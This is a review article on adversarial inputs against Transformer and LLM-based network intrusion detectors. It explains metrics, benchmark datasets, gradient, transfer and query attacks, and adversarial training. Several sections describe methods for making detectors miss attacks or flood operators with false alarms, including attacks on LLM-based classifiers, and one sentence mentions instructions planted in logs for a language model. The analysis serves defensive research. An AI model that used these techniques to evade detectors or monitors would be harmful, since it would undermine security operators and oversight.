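# Adversarial inputs against Transformer-based intrusion detectors, and the defences tested against them

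## How a Transformer turns traffic and logs into alarms

An intrusion detector examines network traffic or system logs and raises an alarm when it classifies activity as malicious. A network detector monitors the traffic passing through a gateway or router, while a host detector monitors the logs, processes and files on a single machine. Most detectors only alert an operator, but some block the connection themselves. Researchers have recently built many detectors around the Transformer, a neural network that uses attention to weigh every part of its input against every other part. Large language models use the same kind of network. *Transformers and Large Language Models for Efficient Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kheddar, 2024) reviews 103 papers on such detectors. They score well on public test data, but small deliberate changes to the traffic or logs can cause them to misclassify activity.

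Signature-based detectors remain common. Snort and Suricata, two well-known examples, compare traffic with rules that describe known attacks. An alarm is easy to check because the operator can look up which rule fired. But nobody can write a rule for an attack that is still unknown. Campos (2026) points out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that signatures therefore miss attacks that exploit unreported flaws.

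A learned detector derives its criteria from examples. In supervised training, each example is labelled as benign, malicious or a specific type of attack, and the model fits a boundary between the classes. An anomaly detector trains only on ordinary activity and raises an alarm when it detects something different. It needs no labelled attacks, but rare, harmless behaviour also sets off alarms, and if an intruder is already active during training, the detector learns to treat that activity as normal. Practitioners have been slow to adopt either kind. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), only a fraction of network monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s.

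### From packets to a label

Computers communicate by exchanging packets, small units of data with a header that gives addresses and other handling information. A program called a flow exporter (common ones are Zeek, Argus and CICFlowMeter) groups packets that have the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. For each group it writes a flow record, a row of statistics about one network connection. A basic record has about a dozen fields, including the start time, duration, packet and byte counts, and the control flags that open and close a connection. CICFlowMeter writes about 80 fields, including statistics on the time between packets.

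The exporter throws away the packets' contents. This lets flow-based detectors keep up with heavy traffic and work on encrypted connections, but it means a flow record cannot show what somebody typed into a web form.

Before the record reaches the model, a preparation step usually removes the addresses, because the model could memorise which laboratory machine launched the attacks. This step also converts categories such as the protocol into numbers and rescales the numeric fields, often by min-max scaling. This replaces a value x with (x − min)/(max − min), where min and max are that field's smallest and largest values in the training data. If byte counts in training ran from 0 to 100,000, a connection that sent 1,024 bytes gets a value of about 0.01. The model then computes a score for each possible label. In the simplest case, it computes only a score for "malicious", and the detector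 raises an alarm when that score passes a threshold.

### Missed attacks, false alarms and the base rate

A false negative is an attack that the detector labels benign. A false positive is benign activity that it labels as an attack. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign records that set off an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real attack. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and is low whenever either is low. When there are several attack types, researchers often report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare attack counts as much as a common one.

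If a network produces a million flow records a day and 100 of them are malicious, a detector with a recall of 0.91 and a 1% false-positive rate catches 91 attacks and misses 9. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms on the 999,900 benign records. Precision is therefore 91 in 10,090, or 0.9%, and F1 is below 0.02. An analyst who spent one minute on each alarm would need 168 hours to review one day's alarms. Accuracy, the share of all records labelled correctly, is still 99%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 99.99%. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

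Ignoring this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Goldschmidt and Chudá illustrate it with a much less extreme ratio of one attack to 100 benign records. Even with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, operators get 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. A test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign records can hide the problem altogether. On such a set, the detector in the earlier example would have a precision of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.95.

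All these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so researchers also report measures that cover every threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign record, so guessing gives 0.5. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Guessing gives an area under this curve equal to the share of attacks in the data, which is 0.0001 in the example. Campos prefers the precision-recall curve, along with precision, recall and F1, for data in which attacks are rare, because 0.91 recall at a 1% false-positive rate looks excellent on a ROC curve but very poor on a precision-recall curve.

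### Attention

A Transformer represents each part of its input as a vector, a list of numbers. The part may be a word, a pair of bytes, a log event or one field of a flow record. From each vector the network computes three more by multiplying it with matrices learned in training: a query, a key and a value. To update one part, it multiplies that part's query with the key of every part, which gives a score for each. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the updated vector is the average of the values under those weights. In matrix form:

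Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here Q, K and V hold all the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key vector. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with d.

Suppose the input has three fields, and the query for "bytes sent" scores 2 against "duration", 1 against itself and 0 against "protocol". Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new vector for "bytes sent" draws mostly on the duration, which is useful because 50 megabytes sent in one second can mean something different from 50 megabytes sent in an hour. A real network runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel and stacks them in layers. Because a weighted average ignores order, models that process sequences add a vector to each part to mark its position.

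Earlier detectors for sequences used recurrent networks, which process one item at a time and carry a running summary forward. Kheddar notes that their performance drops as sequences lengthen. Standard recurrent networks also interpret each log event using only the events before it. Transformers use attention, which connects any two positions directly. BERT, the model behind two of the detectors described here, uses context from both sides and learns by filling in blanks. GPT-style models learn by predicting the next piece of text from what came before.

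### Four kinds of input

The most direct design feeds the numbers in a flow record into the Transformer. Each field becomes a vector, and attention relates the fields to one another. Some versions take a run of consecutive flow records and treat each record as one part of the input. Kheddar reports that they do this because the statistics of malicious and benign flows overlap, so a classifier that handles one flow at a time produces many false positives. Two hundred near-identical connections from one machine in a minute are stronger evidence of an attack than a single failed login.

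*ET-BERT* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that classifies encrypted traffic in general from the raw bytes of packets, with malware as one of five tasks. Each connection is divided into bursts, which are runs of packets travelling in the same direction, and each burst is cut into units of two adjacent bytes. The 65,536 possible units serve as the model's words. The model first trains on about 30 gigabytes of unlabelled traffic, where it learns to predict a hidden 15% of the units from the rest and to tell whether two half-bursts belong together. A shorter second stage, fine-tuning, adapts it to a particular task with labelled examples, which are either single packets or five consecutive packets of a flow. The team removed the Ethernet and IP headers and the port numbers so that the model could not rely on addresses.

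On USTC-TFC, which contains ten kinds of malware traffic and ten of benign traffic, ET-BERT reached an F1 of 99.3%. But an earlier Transformer scored 99.1%, and Lin and colleagues note that the malicious traffic contains unencrypted data, which makes the task easier for every method. Without the first training stage, ET-BERT's F1 on a task of recognising applications behind a VPN fell from 0.94 to 0.56. It is less clear why the model should find any pattern in encrypted bytes. Lin and colleagues argue that real ciphers are imperfectly random, and they support this with 15 statistical tests on each of five ciphers. But only one of the 75 p-values is below 0.01, which is about as many as perfectly random data would produce by chance. The useful signal may come from unencrypted parts of the exchange.

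LogBERT (Guo, Yuan and Wu, 2021) takes sequences of log events and trains only on normal ones, about 5,000 of them. A parser first strips the variable details from each message and keeps the template, called a log key, so "Session 4417 closed after 30 s" and "Session 902 closed after 8 s" become the same key. As in ET-BERT, the model learns to fill in hidden items. A second training objective pulls the vectors of all normal sequences towards a common centre.

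To test a new sequence, the program again hides a share of its keys. For each hidden position, the model ranks all known keys by likelihood. If the true key is not among the top g, the program counts it as anomalous, and a sequence with more than r anomalous keys sets off an alarm. The developers choose g and r on a small validation set. Guo and colleagues measured F1 scores of 82.3% on logs from HDFS, a distributed file system, 90.8% on logs from the BlueGene/L supercomputer and 96.6% on logs from Thunderbird, another supercomputer. DeepLog, a recurrent detector, scored 77.3%, 86.1% and 93.1% on the same logs. The Transformer's recall on HDFS was 78%, so it missed more than a fifth of the anomalies there. The HDFS labels come from handcrafted rules and the BlueGene/L labels from the machine's own alert tags, so they mark faults and irregularities more than break-ins, which limits how well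 the scores measure intrusion detection.

Software updates also cause trouble, because reworded messages produce keys that were not in the model's training data. *Evaluating Language Models for Threat Detection in IoT Security Logs* (Tejero-Fernández and Sánchez-Macián, 2025) discusses this problem, known as log drift, as one reason to use large language models, which can take log text without a parser.

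A language-model detector writes flow or log fields out as text and prompts a large language model for a label. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) defines the detector as f(x) = LM(ser(x)), where ser converts the numerical record x into a prompt and the fine-tuned model LM maps the prompt to a label. A sample prompt in the companion study, *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026), lists five possible labels (normal traffic and four families of attack) and then describes a TCP connection to a web service that lasted 30 seconds, sent 1,024 bytes and received 512. The program counts any answer that is not one of the listed labels as an error.

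Developers can use such a model with instructions alone (zero-shot), add a few solved examples to the prompt (few-shot) or fine-tune it on labelled records. Tejero-Fernández and Sánchez-Macián cite a test on changing log formats in which GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.45 with no examples to 0.93 with a few. In their own comparison on traffic from connected devices, language models beat conventional classifiers at naming the type of attack. They also cite a study of malware detection that found fine-tuned language models too slow and memory-intensive for real-time use. A detector that receives a million records a day would have to process about twelve a second on average.

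Scores vary widely between datasets. In the companion study, Li tested seven open models of 3.8 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets and kept the 27 model-dataset pairs that reached a macro-F1 of at least 0.45. LLaMA3-8B scored 0.99 on HIKARI-2021, a dataset of encrypted traffic with three classes, and 0.45 on CIC-IDS-2018, which simulates a network of several hundred machines. The 0.99 is puzzling because the study lists LLaMA3-8B as not fine-tuned, whereas the paper on smoothing calls fine-tuning on each dataset "non-negotiable".

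### The benchmark datasets and real networks

Captures from working networks contain confidential data, and nobody can be certain which connections in them were attacks. As *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (2021) explains, researchers have therefore built testbeds where they run both the ordinary activity and the attacks, so they know how to label each flow. Five of the resulting datasets recur in tests of adversarial inputs. The figures for RT-IoT2022 come from Li and the UCI Machine Learning Repository (2024), which hosts the data, and the rest come from Goldschmidt and Chudá.

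| Dataset | Collected | Network | Attacks | Fields per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | Small testbed, partly virtual | Nine types, including exploits, worms and denial of service | 49 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 2018 | Virtual network in Amazon's cloud, hundreds of hosts | 14 types, including botnets, password guessing and web attacks | 84 |
| ToN_IoT | 2019 | Small testbed of connected devices, partly virtual | Nine types | 46 |
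| HIKARI-2021 | 2021–22 | Small network, with some real background traffic | Four types | 86 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 2022 | Connected devices such as a smart bulb and a temperature sensor | Password guessing, denial of service, scanning | 83 |

The Australian Centre for Cyber Security released UNSW-NB15. CIC-IDS-2018, also written CSE-CIC-IDS2018, comes from Canada's Communications Security Establishment and the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. HIKARI-2021 mixes synthetic attacks with anonymised real traffic. *Generating Network Intrusion Detection Dataset*, which introduced it, presents labelled encrypted traffic as the dataset's distinguishing feature. Researchers often trim the fields, so studies that name the same dataset may use different inputs. Li, for example, kept 25 fields of CIC-IDS-2018. Li's study also included NSL-KDD, which derives from a military network simulated in 1998. Goldschmidt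 and Chudá no longer recommend NSL-KDD as a benchmark.

An organisation's own traffic differs from all of these datasets. Its users, layout and internet provider affect what normal activity looks like, and the same attack leaves different traces on different networks. In the testbeds, scripts and traffic generators imitate users but produce less varied activity than people do. Attacks are also far too common in the testbeds. According to the counts Campos gives, about one record in eight in UNSW-NB15 is malicious, compared with one in 10,000 in the base-rate example. Some labels are also wrong, because the datasets' creators usually assign them by the time of the attack and the addresses involved. Other researchers have found mislabelled flows in several popular datasets.

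Campos measured how much published scores depend on the way researchers split the data. One attack campaign generates thousands of similar flows, and a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. The tests used decision-tree methods and other conventional classifiers, but this problem lies in the data and would affect a Transformer too. On CIC-IDS2017, the predecessor of the 2018 set, random splits gave an F1 of 0.997 for separating attacks from benign traffic. When Campos kept each campaign (or each day, if the data did not identify campaigns) entirely in either the training or the test set, the best F1 was 0.596. Using a corrected version of the dataset raised it to 0.949, so faulty records caused much of the drop. Part of the drop also occurred because the held-out days sometimes contained attack tools absent from training.

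On UNSW-NB15, the stricter split did less harm as long as the model only had to tell attacks from benign traffic. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, was 99.3%, but it fell to 38.2% when the model had to name the attack type. On CIC-IDS-2018, the best attack-or-benign model missed 31% of the attacks. Performance fell further for some methods when they were trained on one dataset and tested on another. Of three models trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data, one caught 68% of attacks and another 24%, although the attacks in both datasets were made with largely the same tools.

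In these tests, some models did suspiciously well on CIC-IDS-2018 at detecting cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in a web page. The evidence of such an attack is in the content of the web request, which flow records leave out. Campos suspects that the models had learned some quirk of timing or size in the software that generated the attacks. If so, they would probably miss the same attack from a different tool.

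## What an attacker is assumed to know and change

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed to cause a model to make an error. How much a successful attack in a test should worry an operator depends on what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to change. A detector that fails against an attacker with a full copy of the model may still catch attacks by someone who has never seen it. A change that is easy to make in a table of flow records may be impossible to make to a live connection.

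### Hiding attacks and provoking false alarms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The latest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). It classifies attacks by the learning method, the stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out tasks on its own, but most intrusion detectors are predictive models. For these, an earlier edition (NIST, 2025) defines evasion as changing the inputs to a finished model, and poisoning as tampering with the training data or the model itself during training.

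Hiding an attack is an integrity violation in NIST's terms, because the attacker forces the model to make predictions that serve their aims, in this case false negatives. *Evade AI Model*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes this kind of evasion as a step towards a conventional cyberattack. The intruder still wants to steal data or take over a machine, and fooling the detector only gives them more time to do it.

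An attacker can also send harmless activity that the detector labels as an attack. Each false positive is again an integrity violation, but the damage is closer to what NIST calls an availability breakdown, in which other users lose timely and reliable access to a system. The match is imperfect because NIST's examples of availability attacks are poisoning and inputs that use up a model's time or energy. *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, in MITRE's ATLAS, is a more specific match. It describes flooding a system so that analysts waste time reviewing and correcting its mistakes.

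People may eventually stop believing a detector's alarms if many are false. Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr (2024), in *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion*, list alert fatigue and loss of trust among the costs of a high false-positive rate, and MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* treats lost confidence as an attacker's goal in itself. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) examines a similar strategy in text moderation, where a second model checks for attempts to fool the main classifier. The attacker causes the second model to flag text that the classifier still labels correctly. Moderators check the flags, find nothing wrong and may eventually switch the second model off. If an intrusion detector blocks connections automatically, false positives would also cut off legitimate users.

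A detector can resist one of these strategies but not the other. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) tested both on messages from a car's internal network. The five models tested, four based on decision trees and one small neural network, largely resisted attempts to provoke false alarms, but all of them missed significantly more attacks when the attacker tried to hide them. None of the models was a Transformer, so the result may not apply to Transformers.

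The attack success rate often blurs this distinction. Li reports the share of correctly labelled records that the model labels wrongly after the change, pooling benign and malicious records. Li also reports a rate for attacks alone, but it counts any wrong label as a success, even when the model relabels a port scan as denial of service and would still raise an alarm. Hossain and Moriano report the two kinds of error separately, but they divide by all the altered inputs, including those the model got wrong before the change. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 attacks before any change and 28 afterwards, including the original 10. Li's formula gives 18 out of 90, or 20%, and Hossain and Moriano's gives 28%.

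### The worst change within a budget

Most tests limit how far an input may move. Let x be a scaled flow record, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The worst-case change δ is the one that achieves

max L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single field, and ε is the perturbation budget, so all the fields may change by up to ε at once. Some tests instead limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered records, or the number of fields that change. A model that labels x correctly is robust at x if no change within the budget alters the label. An attack searches for a change within the budget that alters it. Finding one shows that the model is not robust at x, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is, because a better search might succeed.

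The change that ε allows depends on how the feature was scaled. If byte counts in the training data ran from 0 to 100,000 and the developers used that range to scale them to between 0 and 1, ε = 0.05 allows a change of 5,000 bytes. An attacker could then raise a connection's count from 1,024 bytes to 6,024, nearly six times as many, but could change a count of 90,000 by less than 6%. If the training data also contained a single transfer of 10 million bytes, the same ε would allow a change of 500,000 bytes.

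Other developers standardise each field by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so ε = 1 allows a change of one standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 20,000 bytes, that is four times the change that ε = 0.05 allowed in the first case, although the ε is 20 times as large. Hossain and Moriano use raw bytes, with values from 0 to 255, and allow changes of up to 1 or 5 steps. Five steps is about 2% of the range, whereas Li's ε = 0.05 would allow almost 13 steps on a field with that range. Ranking detectors from different studies by the ε they withstood would therefore compare different quantities.

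Li tested five budgets from 0.01 to 0.50. Li considers changes below 0.15 plausibly achievable for most flow statistics, and uses the budgets of 0.30 and 0.50 to explore an upper bound. But what is achievable depends on the field. A yes-or-no flag has a range of 1, so ε = 0.05 can turn a 0 into 0.05, a value that no real flag takes. Numerical budgets do not apply to instructions that an attacker plants in log text for a language model to read.

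### Gradients, substitutes and queries

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely and can compute its gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each field. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once and moves every field by the full budget, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. These small moves can add up to a large effect. In a linear model with 83 fields and a weight of 0.5 or −0.5 on each, ε = 0.05 can shift the score by 83 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about 2.1.

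Real detectors are not linear, so the best direction at the starting point may be a poor one further along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and keeping the result within the budget. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, is an ensemble of four attacks that counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Three of the attacks need gradients, while the fourth needs only the model's scores, which helps to expose defences that make the gradient uninformative without making the model more robust.

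Few intruders have the access that a white-box attack assumes. NIST acknowledges that these assumptions are very strong and says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. Its definition also covers adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows what defence is in place. This matters because stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences that researchers had tested only against weak attackers. A defence that stops FGSM may not stop PGD, and one that stops standard PGD may not stop a version designed for that defence.

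An attacker without access to the model can train a substitute, craft inputs against it and try them on the real target. Such inputs often transfer, meaning they also fool the target, because different models trained for the same task tend to learn overlapping boundaries between classes. According to research cited by NIST, how well they transfer depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. Hossain and Moriano used a neural network to craft the inputs for their tree-based models, so those results come from transfer tests, even though they assume an attacker with white-box knowledge.

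Li's attacker has the labelled training data and knows which fields the detector uses, but cannot inspect or query the target. Li calls this black-box, but it is closer to what NIST calls grey-box, which covers the range between full knowledge and almost none and includes attackers who know the features and have data distributed like the training set. Having the training data is a considerable advantage, because an organisation's own traffic is usually confidential. Campos's tests across datasets showed that a model trained on one network can do badly on another, so a substitute model trained on public data might be a poor guide to a detector trained on private traffic.

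Other attacks use feedback from the target. Score-based attacks need the model's confidence in each label, from which they can estimate a gradient. Decision-based attacks need only the final label. NIST reports that recent methods can succeed with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. Getting feedback on that many queries may be harder with a network detector than with an online image classifier, because the detector normally sends its alarms to an operator, and the attacker sees at most whether it blocks a connection. Each query is also traffic that can set off an alarm.

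Research on detectors often assumes a much weaker attacker. *BARS* (2026), which proposes a way to select features that reduce false alarms, assumes that attackers know nothing about the training data, the model or the selected features, and that they use only known types of attack. The justification is that most malicious traffic on real networks belongs to known families. The assumption is reasonable for measuring everyday performance, but good results under it are no evidence that the detector would withstand an attacker who deliberately imitates benign traffic.

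### From a table of features to real traffic

An attacker cannot normally edit a flow record and controls only some of the packets it summarises. Earlier tests often allowed every field to change despite these limits. Li divides the fields into three groups by how much the sender can influence them.

| Group | Example | CIC-IDS-2018 | RT-IoT2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly controllable: the sender sets the value | Number of packets sent | 14 | 27 |
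| Indirectly controllable: the sender can influence the value but not set it | Time between packets across the whole flow | 7 | 32 |
| Uncontrollable: the other end, the network or the monitor determines the value | Size or number of packets returned | 4 | 24 |
| Total | | 25 | 83 |

In Li's tests, the attacker can change only the fields in the first group, each by up to ε. In the linear example, an attacker who can change 27 of the 83 fields can shift the score by about 0.7, compared with 2.1 for one who can change them all. The attacker controls 56% of the fields in CIC-IDS-2018 and 33% in RT-IoT2022, but these shares partly reflect how Li prepared the data. For example, Li had already cut CIC-IDS-2018 from 79 fields to 25 by removing timestamps, near-constant fields and fields that closely tracked others. Grouping the fields also takes judgement, and Li notes that duration, for example,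 could belong in different groups on different networks.

A record can respect these groups and still be impossible, because the fields depend on one another. Suppose a connection sends eight packets with 1,024 bytes in total, an average of 128 bytes each. If a test raises the total to 6,024 bytes, either the average must rise to 753 bytes or the number of packets must rise to about 47. If neither changes, the record describes a connection that cannot exist. Holding fields fixed can create such contradictions. In UNSW-NB15, Li classes the bytes sent as directly controllable and the sending rate as indirectly controllable, so the test can change the bytes but not the rate. Real traffic could match the new record only if the duration changed in exact proportion to the bytes. The test also keeps the returned traffic the same, although a server that receives a different request may send back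 a different answer.

Packet counts must also be whole numbers. Li's method can produce fractions, so the prompt given to the language model may describe a connection with 12.6 packets. To measure the effect of this, Li rounded 17 whole-number fields in NSL-KDD after changing them. Rounding had no measurable effect on the success rate at ε = 0.01, but lowered it by 3.6% at 0.05 and by 22–26% at 0.15 and above. It might seem surprising that rounding had the least effect at the smallest budget. At ε = 0.01, a count that ranges from 0 to 40 can move by at most 0.4, so rounding restores the original value, whereas larger budgets can move it to another whole number. Perhaps the successful changes at the smallest budget were mostly in fields with wide ranges, such as byte counts, but Li does not test this.

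Even a consistent record of whole numbers is useless to the attacker if the attack it describes no longer works. A flood must send enough packets to overwhelm its target, and a data thief must get the stolen file out of the network. Li's tests do not check whether the attack still works, and Li says that they are not equivalent to replaying real traffic.

Messages on a car's internal network are simpler, which let Hossain and Moriano enforce more of the rules. They kept each message's identifier and length fixed, changed only its eight data bytes, and converted the results back to whole numbers between 0 and 255. The altered messages are therefore valid under the network's protocol, but Hossain and Moriano do not claim that the messages keep their meaning. An attack message might no longer have its intended effect after the change, and a benign one might report a false engine temperature,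 which would arguably justify an alarm.

Some researchers build the rules into the attack. NIST describes FENCE, a white-box framework that accounts for dependencies between features, and a method by Sheatsley and colleagues that learns the constraints from data. Both teams found that attacks designed for continuous data such as images often produce impossible records when applied to network data. Pierazzi and colleagues defined problem-space attacks, in which the attacker must produce a real object, such as a working Android app, instead of a list of features. For an intrusion detector, that object would be a sequence of packets or log events.

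Tests on feature tables can overstate the danger by counting impossible records as successes, and can understate it by allowing only small changes (a small ε). Image researchers keep changes small so that a person still recognises the picture, but flow records don't have this constraint. An attacker can triple the length of a connection if the attack still works, which a small ε would rule out.

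## White-box tests on flow records and the effect of adversarial training

In adversarial training, a model trains on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. Researchers have tried this on several detectors that classify flow records, including a few Transformers, and usually report large gains. How much those gains mean depends on the strength of the test attack and whether the researchers compared the same model with and without the training.

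### Training on worst-case inputs

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, written θ, to make the average loss on the training records as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces each record's loss with the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it this form in 2018:

min over θ of the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

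The average is over the training records x and their labels y. The part in brackets is the attacker's search for the most damaging change, and the outer minimisation is a search for weights that make even the best attack have little effect.

For each batch of records, the training program runs an attack, often PGD, on the model in its current state. The altered records keep their true labels, so an altered port scan is still labelled a port scan. The program then computes the loss on the altered records and adjusts the weights to lower it. Each update changes the model's weak points, so the program has to run the attack again on the next batch, which adds a lot of computation. PGD with ten steps computes ten gradients to alter a batch, while FGSM computes only one. Updating the weights takes one more, so training with ten-step PGD needs about eleven times as many gradient computations as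 usual.

Adversarial training can also lower clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered records. Suppose that benign connections average 0.48 on some scaled field and attacks average 0.52. On unaltered data, the field is a weak but useful clue. With ε = 0.05, an attacker can move a typical attack from 0.52 to 0.47, past the benign average, so a model that minimises the worst-case loss learns to give the field little weight. A field on which benign records average 0.2 and attacks 0.9 remains useful. The model ends up relying on fewer clues, and it may misclassify ordinary traffic that the weak ones would have settled. Many teams therefore minimise a mixture of the two losses,

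(1 − λ) × loss on unaltered records + λ × loss on adversarial records,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the emphasis.

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. PGD finds a harmful change but not always the worst one, so a model may learn to resist only the changes PGD finds. The training also covers only changes within the perturbation budget it used.

### A Transformer and an adversarially trained network on UNSW-NB15

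Heydari and Nyarko (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, compared four detectors on UNSW-NB15. One was a Transformer with three layers and four attention heads, and another was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The other two were small feedforward networks, simple neural networks without attention. They had the same layers, but only one had adversarial training.

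All four detectors received 42 standardised fields, so the perturbation budget ε is in standard deviations. During adversarial training, ε rose steadily to 0.2 over 20 passes through the data, so the network trained on weak attacks first. The loss had two extra terms. Gradient alignment penalises differences between the model's gradients on the original and altered records, and feature smoothing penalises differences in the output of the last hidden layer.

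| Detector | Unaltered records | FGSM, ε = 0.15 | PGD, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 93.02% | 61.35% | 61.98% |
| Random forest | 95.18% | 71.57% | 49.80% |
| Feedforward network | 78.56% | 49.78% | 46.50% |
| Feedforward network with adversarial training | 86.04% | 80.49% | 83.70% |

Under PGD, the Transformer lost 31 points of accuracy and the adversarially trained network lost just over two. However, the two detectors also differ in architecture, and Heydari and Nyarko did not train a Transformer on adversarial inputs, so their results cannot show whether the Transformer did badly because of its design or because it had no defence. The two feedforward networks make a fairer comparison, and there adversarial training appears to help a great deal, with accuracy of 83.70% for the network that had it and 46.50% for the one that did not.

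An accuracy of 61.98% is also worse than it looks. Heydari and Nyarko do not state what share of their records were attacks, but accuracy A, precision P and recall R together determine that share, p:

1 − A = p × [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

The left side is the share of records that the detector gets wrong. On the right, the first term in the brackets counts missed attacks and the second counts false alarms. The rounded published figures put p at roughly 60 to 64%. Only one in eight records in the full dataset is an attack, so the study probably used a smaller selection with a higher proportion of attacks. With p at 60 to 64%, labelling every record as an attack would give the same accuracy. Under PGD, the Transformer was no more accurate than that, and the area under its ROC curve was 0.50, the value for guessing.

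The new errors under PGD were almost all false alarms. The PGD figures imply that 613 of every 1,000 records were attacks. On the unaltered records, the Transformer caught 564 of these attacks, missed 49 and raised about 24 false alarms on the 387 benign records. Under PGD, it caught the same number of attacks, so recall stayed at 0.92, but it raised 331 false alarms. PGD would therefore not have helped an intruder hide an attack, but it would have let someone overwhelm the operator with false alarms. FGSM, normally the weaker attack, lowered recall to 0.84, which doubled the number of missed attacks.

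The PGD results for the Transformer are strange in another way. Accuracy fell to 62.19% at ε = 0.01 and hardly changed as the budget grew to 0.15, whereas FGSM at ε = 0.01 left it at 88.30%. The first step of PGD at that budget is the same as FGSM, and the remaining steps can only search within a hundredth of a standard deviation of the original record. A model would have to be very erratic to lose another 26 points that way, so the test may have been faulty.

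The adversarially trained network's 83.70% accuracy at ε = 0.15 is too favourable a figure. Heydari and Nyarko ran PGD for ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so no field could move by more than 0.10, whatever the budget. Their test at ε = 0.15 was in effect a second test at 0.10, and the network's published results for the two budgets are identical. FGSM moves every field by the full 0.15 in one step, and it cut the network's accuracy to 80.49%. The loss of accuracy at this budget is therefore at least 5.5 points instead of 2.3.

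The attacks could also change every field, including those the other end of the connection determines. Li counts only 15 of 41 fields in UNSW-NB15 as directly controllable. Some of the 42 inputs were numeric codes for categories such as the protocol, and a value between two codes corresponds to no protocol. These unrealistic changes make the attacks stronger than a real sender's would be at the same ε.

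A later study suggests that the protection weakens as the budget grows. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, used a baseline with the same extra loss terms and the same two hidden layers, and both trained and tested it with budgets up to ε = 0.3. On 82,332 records from UNSW-NB15, PGD reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 94.23% to 8.92%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 94.88% to 28.70%, which is still worse than random guessing between two classes. The two studies used different selections of records, so the budget may not explain the whole gap between 83.70% in the earlier study and 28.70% in this one.

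Nasir and colleagues tried to improve on this by finding the layers where small changes grow. A change of size ‖δ‖ entering a layer leaves it with size at most σ‖δ‖, where σ is the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Two layers with factors of 3 and 2 can together make a change up to six times larger. Their method, LARAR, measures how far each layer's output shifts under attack and penalises the shift, with a learned weight for each layer. Accuracy under PGD rose from 28.70% to 33.18%. The penalty is unlikely to be the reason, because both learned weights fell from 1 to about −19, and a negative weight rewards larger shifts. The gain may have come from the extra classifiers that LARAR attaches to the hidden layers.

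### Transformers trained on adversarial inputs

In *ThreatFormer-IDS*, Nayak (2026) trained a Transformer on adversarial inputs. The detector examines windows of consecutive flow records from ToN_IoT and labels a window as an attack if any record in it is malicious. Nayak trained it on earlier traffic and tested it on later traffic, a stricter arrangement than the random splits Campos criticised. For the adversarial test, Nayak changed the standardised fields by up to ε and measured the area under the precision-recall curve.

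| Detector | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreatFormer-IDS | 0.956 | 0.932 | 0.904 | 0.872 | 0.839 |
| Plain Transformer | 0.944 | 0.902 | 0.848 | 0.792 | 0.736 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.926 | 0.881 | 0.812 | 0.741 | 0.669 |

ThreatFormer-IDS's lead over the plain Transformer grew from 0.012 on unaltered records to 0.103 at ε = 1. Its training minimised the sum of three losses: one for classifying unaltered windows, one for classifying windows altered by PGD, and one for filling in hidden parts of a window. Adversarial training may not explain all of the growth in the lead, because the plain Transformer also lacked the third loss. Learning to fill in hidden fields could itself make a model less sensitive to changes in any one of them.

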